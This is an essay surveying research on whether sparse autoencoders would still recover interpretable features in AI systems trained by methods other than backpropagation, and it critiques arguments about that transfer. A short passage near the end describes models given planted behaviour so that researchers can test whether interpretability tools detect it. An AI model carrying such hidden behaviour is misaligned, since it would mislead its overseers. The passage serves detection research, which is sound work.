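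The handicaps were also less severe than they sound. Naming depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and only one of the three versions had a frozen encoder. In that version, only about 30% of latents had naming scores above 0.7. The frozen decoder in the table wasn't entirely random, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations.

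The soft-frozen latents could turn by up to 37 degrees from their starting directions, the most that a cosine similarity limit of 0.8 allows. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent could reach a given feature is below $10^{-315}$, so these latents can't match the features exactly. But a latent that turns as far as it can towards a feature reaches a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in this layer typically have about 0.02. So the good scores might partly reflect features the latents had approximately learned. That is harder to argue for a stricter limit of 0.95, where a latent can reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with a feature, but the soft-frozen version still scored 0.68 on editing and 0.64 on probing.

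The editing score can also mislead, because an edit that changes nothing still averages about 0.5. It gets full marks for leaving other facts alone and none for changing the intended one. One frozen autoencoder for Llama explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained one scored 0.527, so on that layer the test could hardly distinguish a good autoencoder from a useless one.

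Even with these reservations, the results show that good scores on naming, probing and editing don't establish recovery, though they don't show that recovery failed. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's success on artificial data was an artefact of the simple setup, because TopK autoencoders with frozen parts remained competitive on Gemma. But that inference relies on the same scores they had found can't detect recovery, and TopK also did best on the more structured SynthSAEBench.

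Chanin examined the scores from SAEBench, the standard test suite. He ran each test five times on one fixed autoencoder for the same layer of Gemma. For probing with a single latent, he estimates that the scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 before the difference is reliable, which is slightly more than the gap that Korznikov and colleagues found. Two other tests, which delete latents and measure the effect on a classifier, gave lower scores as training went on in some standard versions, so anyone who relied on those scores would choose an untrained autoencoder over a trained one.

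Naming scores were much steadier, with a reliable difference of 0.016, but a steady score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked several tests against artificial data with known features, but couldn't check naming or editing this way because artificial features have no meanings to describe and no language model to edit. Plain reconstruction error distinguished autoencoders most clearly, yet in Korznikov's experiment it revealed little about recovery.

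*SAE-Audit* (2026) reports a more favourable comparison, in which latents scored higher for interpretability on clinical-trial documents than the same number of random directions. Those random directions involved no training, whereas every handicapped autoencoder on Gemma had learned something.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

The Apollo Research post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that even a dictionary that recovered every sparse feature of the activations might not match the features of the model. It suggests defining features of the activations as those that give the shortest description of the activations. Features of the model would be those that make the causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible, with the fewest connections between features in different layers.

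A sparse autoencoder can look successful by capturing structure in the data that the network ignores. Suppose a network receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treats them as unrelated. If every example in the data lies on a complicated curve, the activations will too. An autoencoder may then use different latents to represent different parts of that curve, even though the network doesn't use the curve. Heap's random networks are an extreme case, because none of the structure in their activations was learned.

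Even if the network does use a curve, it may divide the curve differently than the autoencoder does. In another of the post's examples, an autoencoder covers a curve with 500 latents, while the network represents it with 100 directions, which are close together where precision matters for later layers and far apart elsewhere. The activations don't show where precision matters.

The post's last example is about how networks calculate. Suppose a network has to work out $x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 3. Cut down to three neurons, it could compute

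$$h = \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)\big)$$

and output $h_1 + 2h_2 + 2h_3$. This gives exactly 0, 1, 4 and 9 at the whole numbers and is slightly too high in between. The next layer reads only one direction, $(1, 2, 2)$, and that direction is the network's feature for $x^2$.

The activations form a line with two bends. An autoencoder could rebuild them perfectly from the directions of the three straight stretches, $(1,0,0)$, $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$, and each latent would have an accurate name, such as "$x$ is above 1". But none of these directions is the one the network uses. If the next layer read only $h_1$, the network would output $x$ instead of $x^2$, but the activations, and therefore the dictionary, would be the same.

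In this small case, one could find the directions that matter by looking at the next layer's weights. The post describes a hypothetical layer with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions at once, each spread over ten neurons. There, the directions that matter would be hard to pick out even with the weights. Many other directions would look interpretable because they would be active on inputs related to the same task.

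One commenter replied that a layer's activations are a good place to start because they contain everything the network needs for its prediction. Another proposed keeping the dictionary and using the rest of the network to work out how its latents combine. A co-author answered that one could do the same with individual neurons, which represent the activations perfectly. In his view, the whole purpose of a decomposition is to find the right units, so anyone who needs the rest of the network to find them has conceded that the activations alone are not enough. He agreed that the post has no conclusive argument, which he said is why its title includes "may be".

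We don't yet know how often real networks behave like these examples. The three-neuron network proves only that the activations don't determine what a network uses. Activations could still be a good guide in practice if training tends to produce networks whose computations follow the sparse structure of their activations. Editing experiments offer some evidence about whether it does, but the soft-frozen latents did as well as fully trained ones on Gemma's editing test.

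### Readable latents from a new kind of system

Suppose someone trains a language model by evolutionary search or predictive coding, and an autoencoder finds thousands of latents in it with accurate names. This would not establish that the new system has sparse, linear features or that the tool works on it, because the latents in Heap's random networks, which had no learning rule, got similar naming scores. At most, the names would mean that the conditions hold for the words in the input, and we may still learn nothing about what the system learned to do with those words.

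Readable latents are strong evidence that the conditions hold only if they appear much more often when the conditions hold than when they don't. Suppose readable latents appear 90% of the time when the conditions hold and 80% of the time when they don't. Finding them should then raise a 50% estimate that the conditions hold to only about 53%.

Readable latents would be stronger evidence that the conditions hold if many of those in the later layers responded to a wide range of tokens, since Heap and colleagues found such latents only in trained networks. They would also be stronger evidence in a system that plays chess, where the input isn't already divided into meaningful words. Unreadable latents would be weak evidence that the conditions fail, because three of the four designs Korznikov tested missed nearly all the features in data where the fourth, TopK, recovered almost every one.

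## What the conditions owe to data, architecture, objective and learning rule

Whether sparse autoencoders would work on a system that learns differently depends on why they work on today's networks, to the extent that they do. If features are sparse and linear because the world is structured that way, replacing backpropagation should change little, but if gradient descent makes them sparse and linear, replacing it could remove these conditions entirely. Researchers rarely vary the parts of a learning paradigm one at a time, so most of the evidence comes from theory, small networks and experiments designed for other purposes.

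### Sparse causes in the data

Most things are absent from any given scene. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) describes the world as a long list of hidden variables, such as whether an elephant is present, of which only a few are non-zero at once. If a network represents these variables, few of its features will be active at once, however its parameters were set. A later version of the paper is titled *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026).

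Sparse causes don't guarantee a linear representation. Klindt and colleagues passed photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together through an image network. The sum of the activation vectors for the dog and the cat resembled the vector for the picture of both. Over ten such examples, the resemblance was well above the baseline ($p < 10^{-5}$). The same test on raw pixels found no significant resemblance ($p \approx 0.88$), since two overlaid photographs look like a blur, not a photograph of two animals. The additivity therefore came from the network and not from the sparsity of the scene. Text is an easier case, because each token enters a language model as its own vector. This may be why even the random networks of the previous section had readable latents.

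In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, superposition appeared only when features were sparse. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied the same kind of network with 10,000 equally common features. The network squeezes a list of strengths $a$ into a layer of width $d$ and then tries to recover the list:

$$x = Wa, \qquad \hat{a} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x + b)$$

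Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature, and a column of zeros means that the network ignores the feature.

We can work out roughly when it pays to represent everything. Suppose there are $m$ features, $k$ of them active on average, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2. Ignoring a feature costs about $4k/3m$ in expected squared error. If the network represents all the features, each one instead costs about $2k^2\ln(m/k)/3dm$, because the others interfere with it. Dividing the second cost by the first gives

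$$\frac{k \ln(m/k)}{2d}.$$

Full representation is therefore worthwhile once the width exceeds some constant times $k\log(m/k)$, the same expression as in the compressed sensing requirement. With $k = 50$ features active out of $m = 10{,}000$, $k\ln(m/k)$ is about 265.

Trained networks behaved much as this calculation predicts. Below the critical width, they represented some features well and others hardly at all, even though all were equally common. When some features were more common than others, the networks assigned directions to the more common ones first. At every width, the networks represented more features than they had coordinates.

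This is encouraging for sparse autoencoders because it suggests that a layer too narrow for its data will hold fewer features instead of an unreadable mixture of all of them. But the toy network's task is to recover every feature with one weighted sum and a ReLU, which is also what a sparse autoencoder's encoder computes, and a language model has no such task. The researchers also generated the features to be sparse. The toy networks therefore show what sparse data and a suitable objective can produce together, but they aren't evidence of how sparse features are in the world.

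### Word vectors made without a neural network

Older work on word meanings suggests that the data can do a lot without any help from a neural network. Researchers used to build word vectors by counting how often words occurred near each other. One common score for a pair of words $a$ and $b$, called positive pointwise mutual information, is

$$\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}\right).$$

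The score is zero for words that occur together no more often than chance would predict. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of factorising a matrix, then compresses the table of scores into vectors with a few hundred coordinates, without using a neural network or backpropagation.

According to Klindt and colleagues, Murphy and colleagues turned word vectors of this kind into sparse, non-negative codes in 2012 and tested how readable they were. In the test, people have to find the intruder in a list of related words, such as "elephant" in "one, two, three, elephant". If a coordinate has a clear meaning, the words that score highly on it belong together and the intruder stands out. People found it 46% of the time with 300-coordinate SVD vectors and 92% with the sparse codes. In a later study of several other kinds of word vector, sparse coding raised accuracy from 57% to 71%.

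Word statistics therefore seem to contain sparse structure that a dictionary method can find before any network has learned from them. But Murphy's sparse codes were only about as good as the SVD vectors at predicting people's behaviour and brain scans, so their advantage was mostly that they were easier to read. The random networks showed that readable units are weak evidence of recovery. Both findings suggest that much of the readability of SAE latents comes from language itself and would survive a change of learning rule. Neither shows whether the features a network computes from the text, rather than those already in it, would also be sparse and linear.

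### Width and linear read-outs

Architecture matters partly because it sets a network's width, and two networks with the same data and objective but different widths can fall on opposite sides of Guo's threshold. It also determines how later parts of a network read a layer. A language model ends by taking the dot product of its final activations with a vector for each token, so information in those activations can affect the prediction only through a dot product. Earlier layers also start many of their computations by multiplying the activations by a matrix. These operations give the network a reason to use linear features, which a system that stored information in, say, the precise timing of spikes would lack.

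Most of this is true of many designs besides the transformer. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (EleutherAI, 2024) tested whether interpretability methods designed for transformers also work on Mamba and RWKV. These are recurrent networks, which keep a compressed running summary of the text as they read, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token. One method steers a model by adding the average difference between two sets of activations. Another, the tuned lens, uses a learned linear map to turn a middle layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. EleutherAI also tried to extract correct answers from models fine-tuned to give false ones under certain conditions. Most of the methods worked, and some worked better after the group adapted them to the running summary.

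Steering and the tuned lens both depend on useful directions in the activations, so their success on Mamba and RWKV is fair evidence that linear features don't require a transformer. It isn't evidence about sparsity, because neither method requires that only a few features be active at once. Mamba and RWKV, like transformers, learn to predict text by backpropagation, so the comparison changes the architecture but not the kind of data, the objective or the learning rule.

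### What minimising the loss implies

Klindt and colleagues give a more general reason to expect linear features, based on the objective. In their framework, networks trained for classification recover the world's hidden variables, but mixed together by a linear map. Sparse coding then separates the variables. Since nobody knows the true variables, the last step is to check the result with tests of readability.

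The claim about classification rests on a theorem in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024). In its simplified form, each class $c$ has a unit vector $v_c$. The hidden variables of an example of class $c$ form another unit vector $z$, with probability proportional to $e^{\kappa\, v_c \cdot z}$, so examples of a class cluster around $v_c$. An unknown function $G$ turns $z$ into an input, such as a picture, and must give different inputs for different $z$. The network $f$ turns the input into activations, and a linear read-out gives class $c$ the score $w_c \cdot f$. Training minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.

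The main idea takes only a few lines. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true log-odds of class $c$ over class $c'$ as $\kappa(v_c - v_{c'})\cdot z$. The network's log-odds are $(w_c - w_{c'})\cdot f(G(z))$. At the minimum, the two must be equal:

$$(w_c - w_{c'})\cdot f(G(z)) = \kappa\,(v_c - v_{c'})\cdot z$$

Each pair of classes gives one such equation. With enough classes in sufficiently varied directions, we can solve the equations for $f(G(z))$, and the solution is a linear function of $z$. With two hidden variables, three such classes are enough. The network therefore recovers the hidden variables up to a linear map, however complicated the process that turned them into pictures.

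The argument assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss, but it doesn't depend on how. An evolved network that reached the same minimum would have the same property. If this were the whole explanation, the learning rule would be irrelevant as long as it could reach that minimum. The labels don't have to mean anything either, since the theorem also covers a task in which every training example is its own class.

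But real training stops short of the minimum, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that two networks with the same imperfect loss are equally linear. It also covers only the activations that the final read-out uses, whereas researchers often train sparse autoencoders on middle layers. It requires the layer to have exactly as many coordinates as there are hidden variables, whereas superposition involves layers with fewer coordinates than features. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this last limitation. The theorem of Zhou and Klindt, described earlier, partly addresses it by assuming that the labels depend on the sparse features only through a smaller set of measurements.

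None of this produces sparsity. In Reizinger's theorem, the hidden variables lie on a sphere and are typically all non-zero. Klindt and colleagues add sparsity at the next step, as an assumption about the world. So even if the theory is right, minimising the loss explains at most the linearity condition, and the data still have to meet the sparsity condition, that few features are active.

Klindt and colleagues also describe a limit to additivity. If the activations for "a blue triangle and a red square" were the sum of parts for blue, triangle, red and square, they would be identical to the activations for "a red triangle and a blue square". A network that has to tell the two apart must represent something more, such as a separate feature for each combination. How far features add up may therefore depend on which distinctions the objective rewards.

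For language models, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, give a similar argument based on next-token prediction. Let $f$ be the final activations for a context and $u$ the read-out vector of a token. The model's log-odds of "king" over "queen" are $f\cdot(u_{\text{king}} - u_{\text{queen}})$. Suppose that, in contexts that leave the person's sex open, the odds of male over female are always the same, for rulers and parents alike. If the model has learned these odds, then

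$$f\cdot(u_{\text{king}} - u_{\text{queen}}) = f\cdot(u_{\text{father}} - u_{\text{mother}})$$

for every such context. The two differences must therefore agree in every direction that those contexts cover, and "male" has a consistent direction there.

This again depends on the data and on accurate predictions, and any learning rule that predicted well would be enough. But real concepts are seldom so independent. Jiang and colleagues found linear features in their simulations even without that independence, so they proposed gradient descent as another cause.

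### The part gradient descent may play

Some tokens are impossible in some contexts. If a text has established that a ruler is male, "queen" should have a probability of zero. A language model's probabilities are proportional to exponentials of dot products, so they never reach zero. They can only approach it as the gap between two scores grows. The gap can grow along many directions, and gradient descent selects a particular one.

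For example, suppose that the activations are $(1, 0)$ after a text about a male ruler and $(-1, 0)$ after one about a female ruler, and let $v = u_{\text{king}} - u_{\text{queen}}$. The loss from the two impossible tokens is then roughly

$$e^{-v_1} + e^{-v_1} = 2e^{-v_1}.$$

The loss depends only on the first coordinate, so gradient descent keeps increasing $v_1$ and leaves $v_2$ at its starting value. In the long run, $v$ points along $(1, 0)$ wherever it started. If the same contexts train the difference between "father" and "mother", that difference also ends up parallel to $v$. A search that made random changes and kept any that lowered the loss could instead leave one difference at $(10, 10)$ and the other at $(10, -10)$. Both have the same tiny loss, but they are perpendicular, so "male" would have no consistent direction.

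Jiang and colleagues prove that gradient descent aligns the token differences in a simplified part of the training problem, where the contexts' activations are held fixed. They extend the proof to the case where the activations and token vectors both change, if training starts from perpendicular vectors of equal length. In simulations with three to seven yes-or-no concepts, the token differences for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. Training with Adam, another gradient method, gave a similar pattern. Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, showed some of the predicted alignment, but much less than the simulations.

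This is the best theoretical reason to think that the learning rule matters for linearity, but it is a modest one because Jiang and colleagues tested no method that works without gradients. A different rule might also tend to produce parallel directions, or the next layers of a deep network might make them more likely for other reasons.

The learning rule can also affect how many features a network represents. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy networks on the same data with different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks a network's parameters slightly at every training step. The networks had between 10 and 100 coordinates in which to represent 1,000 features. With strong weight decay, they represented roughly as many features as they had coordinates. With weak weight decay, or a reversed version that pulled every feature's vector towards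 length one, they represented nearly all the features along overlapping directions (strong superposition). Liu and colleagues also found strong superposition in all four families of open language models they analysed.

Weight decay could equally be called part of the objective, since under plain gradient descent it is equivalent to a penalty on large parameters. It changed only how many features had directions. The toy design gives every represented feature a single direction with or without weight decay, so an autoencoder trained on a network with strong weight decay would mostly miss rare features because the network had dropped them.

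### Evolved and trained pictures

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent with evolution more directly. It uses networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network drew each picture, computing each pixel's colour from its position and its distance from the centre. Visitors chose the parents of the next generation from 15 pictures at a time, and an evolutionary algorithm varied the weights and wiring of the parents' networks. After many generations, one line produced a picture of a skull.

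Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved skull network into standard layers, gave it new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two networks' skulls look identical. Colouring each pixel by how active a given unit is there shows how each network draws its skull. In the evolved network, most units have symmetrical patterns, and some correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. Changing one weight opens the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, the units' patterns are disorderly and have no left-right symmetry until the output, and changing any one weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured" and "entangled", and the evolved one's "unified" and "factored". Looking at the trained network's activations along other directions, found by principal component analysis, didn't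 reveal a hidden order.

So two networks can have the same architecture and output but represent things very differently, which means good performance alone doesn't establish that a representation is good. The comparison doesn't show that gradient descent is the cause, because the evolved network's history differed in other ways too. It grew from a smaller network, people chose its ancestors because they liked the pictures, and nobody set out to produce a skull. Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary algorithms to produce fractured representations too, especially when the search has a single fixed target.

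Later experiments changed some of these factors separately. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested the wiring by keeping the evolved network's sparse connections and retraining the remaining weights with Adam. The new units were partly orderly and tended markedly towards left-right symmetry. Do and colleagues also started from densely connected networks and repeatedly removed units that closely resembled others in the same layer, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and again made the units more orderly.

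They measured order as the share of weights one can change slightly while a vision-language model still recognises the picture. Networks cut to the same size by three standard methods scored zero on the skull, a butterfly and an apple, while theirs scored above zero on all three. The measure is rather crude, since a weight with no visible effect also counts as orderly. Still, the comparison suggests architecture accounts for some of the difference one might otherwise attribute to evolution.

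The selection of parents also matters. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with a vision-language model. The resulting skull network changed fairly smoothly when the researchers altered single weights, and was much less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent. But unlike in the network that people had bred, no weight neatly controlled the mouth or the eyes. Evolution produced both the model-selected and the human-selected networks, so the learning rule alone can't explain the difference between them.

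Researchers have also kept gradient descent and changed the objective. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder to reconstruct a picture network's activations, and penalised the network when the autoencoder did badly. The network still drew nearly the same butterfly, but its units followed the butterfly's symmetry much more closely. They then applied the method to a small transformer that was learning division modulo 97. Such networks often memorise their training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the extra penalty, the transformer learned to solve new examples in about a twelfth as many steps as with weight decay alone. They conclude that open-ended evolution may not be necessary for orderly representations.

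*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) reaches a similar view, starting from a network built by hand to compute $|x|$, with one weight that sets the slope on both sides of zero. When this network was retrained only on positive numbers, to a slightly different slope and then back, it stayed accurate on negative numbers. Networks that had learned $|x|$ by gradient descent forgot much more. If the new slope was too different, though, gradient descent broke the hand-built network's symmetry. In further experiments, an added loss term trained new networks to copy an orderly representation, and these also forgot less, so gradient descent can evidently reach such representations when the objective rewards them.

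None of these studies trained a sparse autoencoder, and a representation can be orderly in their sense without being sparse. For example, a unit that tracks the skull's overall shape may be far from zero at most pixels. The input to a picture network is just a position, so its activation vectors all lie on a two-dimensional surface, and it isn't clear what "a few features out of many" would mean there. Sheppard's penalty may even hinder a sparse autoencoder, because it seems to push activations towards curved surfaces with few dimensions, which autoencoders tend to cover with many latents.

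Fracturing could still affect what a dictionary looks like. Kumar and colleagues imagine a language model that counts bricks by one mechanism and apples by another. An accurate dictionary of that model's features might have a separate latent for each. A reader who expected one latent for counting could then blame the autoencoder for a fault in the model.

### Local learning rules

A Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, changes a connection according to the activity of the two units it joins. Sparse coding can work in this way. As *Continual Learning with Hebbian Plasticity in Sparse and Predictive Coding Networks* (2024) explains, sparse-coding networks assume that the input is a sum of dictionary directions plus Gaussian noise, and that the strengths follow a Laplace distribution, which is sharply peaked at zero. Finding the most probable strengths $c$ for an input $x$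 then means minimising

$$\|x - \Phi c\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |c_i|,$$

where the columns of $\Phi$ are the dictionary. Apart from allowing negative strengths, this is the same as the original loss of a sparse autoencoder.

To learn the dictionary, the network computes the error $e = x - \Phi c$ and changes each connection by

$$\Delta \Phi_{ji} = \eta\, e_j c_i,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The rule is local, because it uses only the error at one end of the connection and the activity at the other. But if we differentiate the loss with respect to $\Phi_{ji}$, we get $-2e_j c_i$, so this Hebbian rule is also gradient descent. In a single layer like this, the two learning rules are the same thing. They differ in deeper networks, where backpropagation has to carry the error back through other layers.

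Other work also connects sparse codes with local rules. *Active Inference in Hebbian Learning Networks* (2023) explains that when units in a layer compete, Hebbian learning leads them to learn complementary features. The review *Predictive Coding* (2021) describes a few studies that added sparsity terms to deep predictive-coding networks, and notes that the results closely resemble methods for solving sparse linear equations.

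In these examples, the sparsity comes from a penalty or from competition that the designers built in. A local rule doesn't make activity sparse by itself, so a predictive-coding network without such a penalty or competition might have dense features. With one, its units may already form a sparse code, and researchers could try reading them directly without a sparse autoencoder. A deep network that learned by a local rule with no sparsity term is the more interesting case, but no published study appears to have trained a sparse autoencoder on any network that learned without backpropagation.

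### Recordings from brains

Brains are capable systems that probably didn't learn by backpropagation. Sparse coding began as a theory about them, but Olshausen and Field's evidence for it is indirect, because their model learned from images rather than recordings of cells.

Klindt and colleagues describe their earlier work that did use recorded responses to pictures. They formed "virtual neurons", weighted sums of real neurons' activity, and found them easier to interpret on average than single neurons. The same was true in artificial image networks. This makes it more plausible that directions are a better unit than neurons in brains too, but a direction can be easy to interpret without being one of a few active features.

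*Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash and colleagues, 2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to the activations of POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice to predict things such as what a mouse was seeing. The study therefore tested the autoencoder on a transformer, not directly on neurons. The autoencoder's latents responded more selectively than the transformer's own units to the direction and speed of moving stripes, and the transformer lost only about five percentage points of accuracy when it used the reconstructed activations. But the transformer had learned by backpropagation, so we can't tell whether the selectivity reflects the mouse's brain or the transformer's way of decoding it. The code also wasn't very sparse, since the best version kept 20 of 192 latents active for a transformer layer of width 64.

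The answer may also differ between parts of the same brain. Klindt and colleagues note that movement control often relies on patterns spread across many neurons, but such codes seem less common in visual areas. They suggest that brains may balance sparse and distributed codes flexibly. If so, a sparse autoencoder might work well on recordings from an animal's visual cortex and badly on recordings from its motor cortex, even if both areas learned by the same rule.

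## The forecasting mistake, premise by premise

Someone who wonders whether work on sparse autoencoders will outlast today's language models might find this argument reassuring:

1. A sparse autoencoder needs only activations.
2. The systems that succeed today's will have activations.
3. So researchers will be able to run sparse autoencoders on those systems.
4. So work on sparse autoencoders will keep its value.

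The argument doesn't establish its conclusion, though the conclusion may turn out to be true. The argument sounds even more convincing when shortened to a single remark, such as "SAEs only need activations, so they'll carry over to whatever comes next".

### The missing premise

The step from the third line to the fourth relies on an unstated premise, that a tool gives correct results on any system where researchers can run it. This premise could fail for a future system with a layer of width 1,000 that represents 10,000 features, with 5,000 of them active on a typical input. Researchers could record the activations and train an autoencoder on them, and it would return a dictionary. But infinitely many combinations of feature strengths would produce the same 1,000 numbers, so researchers couldn't tell from the activations which combination was the true one.

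The missing premise already has exceptions within the current paradigm. Three of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested ran without trouble on artificial activations but recovered almost none of the features used to generate them.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the ambiguity of "needs". If it means what a researcher has to supply, the first line is roughly true, but the fourth doesn't follow. If it means everything that must be true for the output to be correct, the fourth line more or less follows, but the first is false. The argument seems to work only because readers accept the first line in one sense and the conclusion in the other.

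A more careful defender could say that a tool usually works where researchers can run it. This might be true, and the methods EleutherAI moved from transformers to Mamba and RWKV are some evidence for it. But the argument would then rest on a track record, and sparse autoencoders don't appear to have one on networks that learned without backpropagation.

A smaller problem is that a tool can work and still lose its value. *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that attempts to use "many-to-many maps" of models' internals for practical tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. Researchers went looking for new approaches, even though AI systems were still learning the same way as before.

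### Whether a successor will have activations

In a trivial sense it will, because every program keeps numbers in memory. There is also a decent argument that the numbers will be the familiar kind. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is very likely to run on neural networks, since the brain is a neural network and is generally intelligent. It also predicts that AGI will probably use deep learning.

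The brain is an awkward example for a forecast about tools, though, because nobody can record all of its activity. An autoencoder needs many fixed-length vectors in which each coordinate always means the same thing. For its results to matter, those vectors must also contain whatever the system uses to make decisions.

In a 1996 experiment, Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm to configure a chip to distinguish two audio tones. The resulting circuit needed some parts that had no connection to the path from input to output, because it exploited electromagnetic effects between neighbouring components. An accurate record of only the digital signals along the connected path would have missed part of the computation.

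Something similar could happen without any change in how networks learn. *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, a project that the research group Groundless credits to Matt Farr and others, lists several developments that could undermine interpretability. In the mildest, the model stays the same but gains new tools. Suppose researchers had found a latent that reliably fires when a model is following a long plan. If engineers then give the model a shared file for its plans, the model may keep the plan there and handle one step at a time. The latent may then never fire, even though researchers can still record the activations as easily as before.

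The systems at the other end of the list, which modify their own architecture, might not keep a fixed set of coordinates long enough to train an autoencoder. In every case, outside researchers can read activations only if the developer lets them.

The premise is still plausible. In a forum discussion of paradigm shifts, one participant pointed out that even large architecture changes, such as Mamba, often keep many or most of the components of earlier designs. But whether a future model will have activations is too easy a test, so a forecaster should ask whether researchers will be able to get enough of the right ones.

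### The opposite mistake

People can also make the opposite mistake. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders for language models on networks trained by backpropagation, and a successor may learn in some other way, so people conclude that the tool will fail on it. They are inferring what the tool depends on from where it came from, which requires the unstated premise that a tool works only on the kind of system it was developed on.

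William Gosset developed the t-test while working for the Guinness brewery, where he had to draw conclusions from small samples. Psychologists and doctors now use it on data unrelated to brewing. It fails on their data when the observations aren't independent, as it would have on Gosset's. Sparse coding began with natural images and later worked on word counts.

The learning rule can affect an autoencoder's success only through the representation it produces, so anyone who predicts failure should be able to name what would change in that representation. For example, they might argue that a certain local rule spreads each feature's activity over most inputs, which is a real and testable reason for pessimism. Pointing out that the method was developed on networks trained with backpropagation is not enough, because it doesn't identify any property that the new system would lack.

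This mistake can do as much harm as the optimistic one. A research group that makes it may never try the tool on a new kind of system, even though a trial on a small version might take only a few days.

The tool's history does matter in a more limited way. It shows which networks researchers have tested the method on, and they may have adapted it to oddities of those networks without noticing. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) reports that, in publicly released models and autoencoders, how separable an autoencoder's features are depends on architectural choices that may seem incidental. If such choices matter among today's networks, a new paradigm could easily change something important that nobody had thought to list.

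Training can matter in the same way. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies "model organisms", models that researchers give some odd behaviour to test whether interpretability tools detect it. According to the subtitle, how interpretable these models are "strongly depends on training methodology". One of the tools was a ready-made autoencoder with 16,384 latents for a small Google model. The researchers applied it to fine-tuned versions of the model and measured what share of the most active latents related to the planted behaviour.

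If the method of fine-tuning can make this much difference, a new learning rule might too. But an autoencoder made for the original model may no longer suit its fine-tuned versions, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that their features are less sparse. The study also had only seven control scores, which it says made its baseline imprecise.

Findings like these should make a forecaster less sure that the tool will work elsewhere. They don't justify confidence that it will fail.

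### What people have said about transfer

Researchers in the field are usually careful to avoid both mistakes when they write about transfer.

One of the more optimistic statements is a reply under a blog post by Stephen Casper, a researcher who criticises mechanistic interpretability from an engineer's point of view. A reader asked whether existing interpretability research would become obsolete if transformers were not the final form of AI. The reply was that this would be a problem but not a great worry, since some methods are model-agnostic and "would transfer fine", and others have close analogues for other architectures.

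The reply's example was ROME, a method that changes a fact a model has learned, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, by making a small edit to one weight matrix. According to the reply, ROME is specific to transformers, but the two techniques it combines are more general. One is causal tracing, which corrupts a network's input and then restores its activations one place at a time to see which of them bring back the right answer. The other is rank-one editing, the kind of matrix edit that ROME makes.

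The reply doesn't make the forecasting mistake, or at least not clearly, because it doesn't mention sparse autoencoders and says "some methods", not all. Its weak spot is the inference from "model-agnostic" to "would transfer fine". If "model-agnostic" means that a method works without looking inside the model, this inference has the same gap as the argument about activations, as Kernel SHAP's trouble with correlated inputs shows. The reply may even have been too cautious about ROME.

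The fullest discussion is by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with about thirty authors from companies, universities and non-profits. They observe that most research in the field has focused on three families of models, one for images and two for text. They call how far the findings generalise to other families "currently a somewhat open question". But they report that some methods have moved from transformers to state-space models, the family that includes Mamba. For example, Sharma and colleagues (2024), whom they cite, got ROME's kind of edit to work on Mamba.

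Sharkey and colleagues also separate whether methods transfer from whether conclusions do. An autoencoder might work on a new system but find features quite unlike those in today's models. The method would then transfer, but researchers' existing catalogues of latents would not. A forecast about "work on sparse autoencoders" should specify whether it means the method or the findings.

*MoSSAIC* is the most pessimistic of the three. It uses "substrate" for the layers beneath a system, such as the architecture and the hardware, that researchers normally take for granted. The paper criticises mechanistic interpretability for tacitly making two bets. One is that networks will keep the same kind of internal structure as AI advances, and the other is that researchers will still be able to use that structure to predict what a system does.

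The project addresses the right kind of question, because these bets are about success conditions. But it explains the bet on stability as "no substantial changes to architecture or paradigm", which is too simple for sparse autoencoders, because sparse, linear features could survive a change of architecture or disappear from transformers without one. The project does not predict failure. A later post in the series says that a drastic shift "might" set interpretability back or, at worst, make it obsolete, and acknowledges that researchers have made progress in adapting existing techniques to Mamba.

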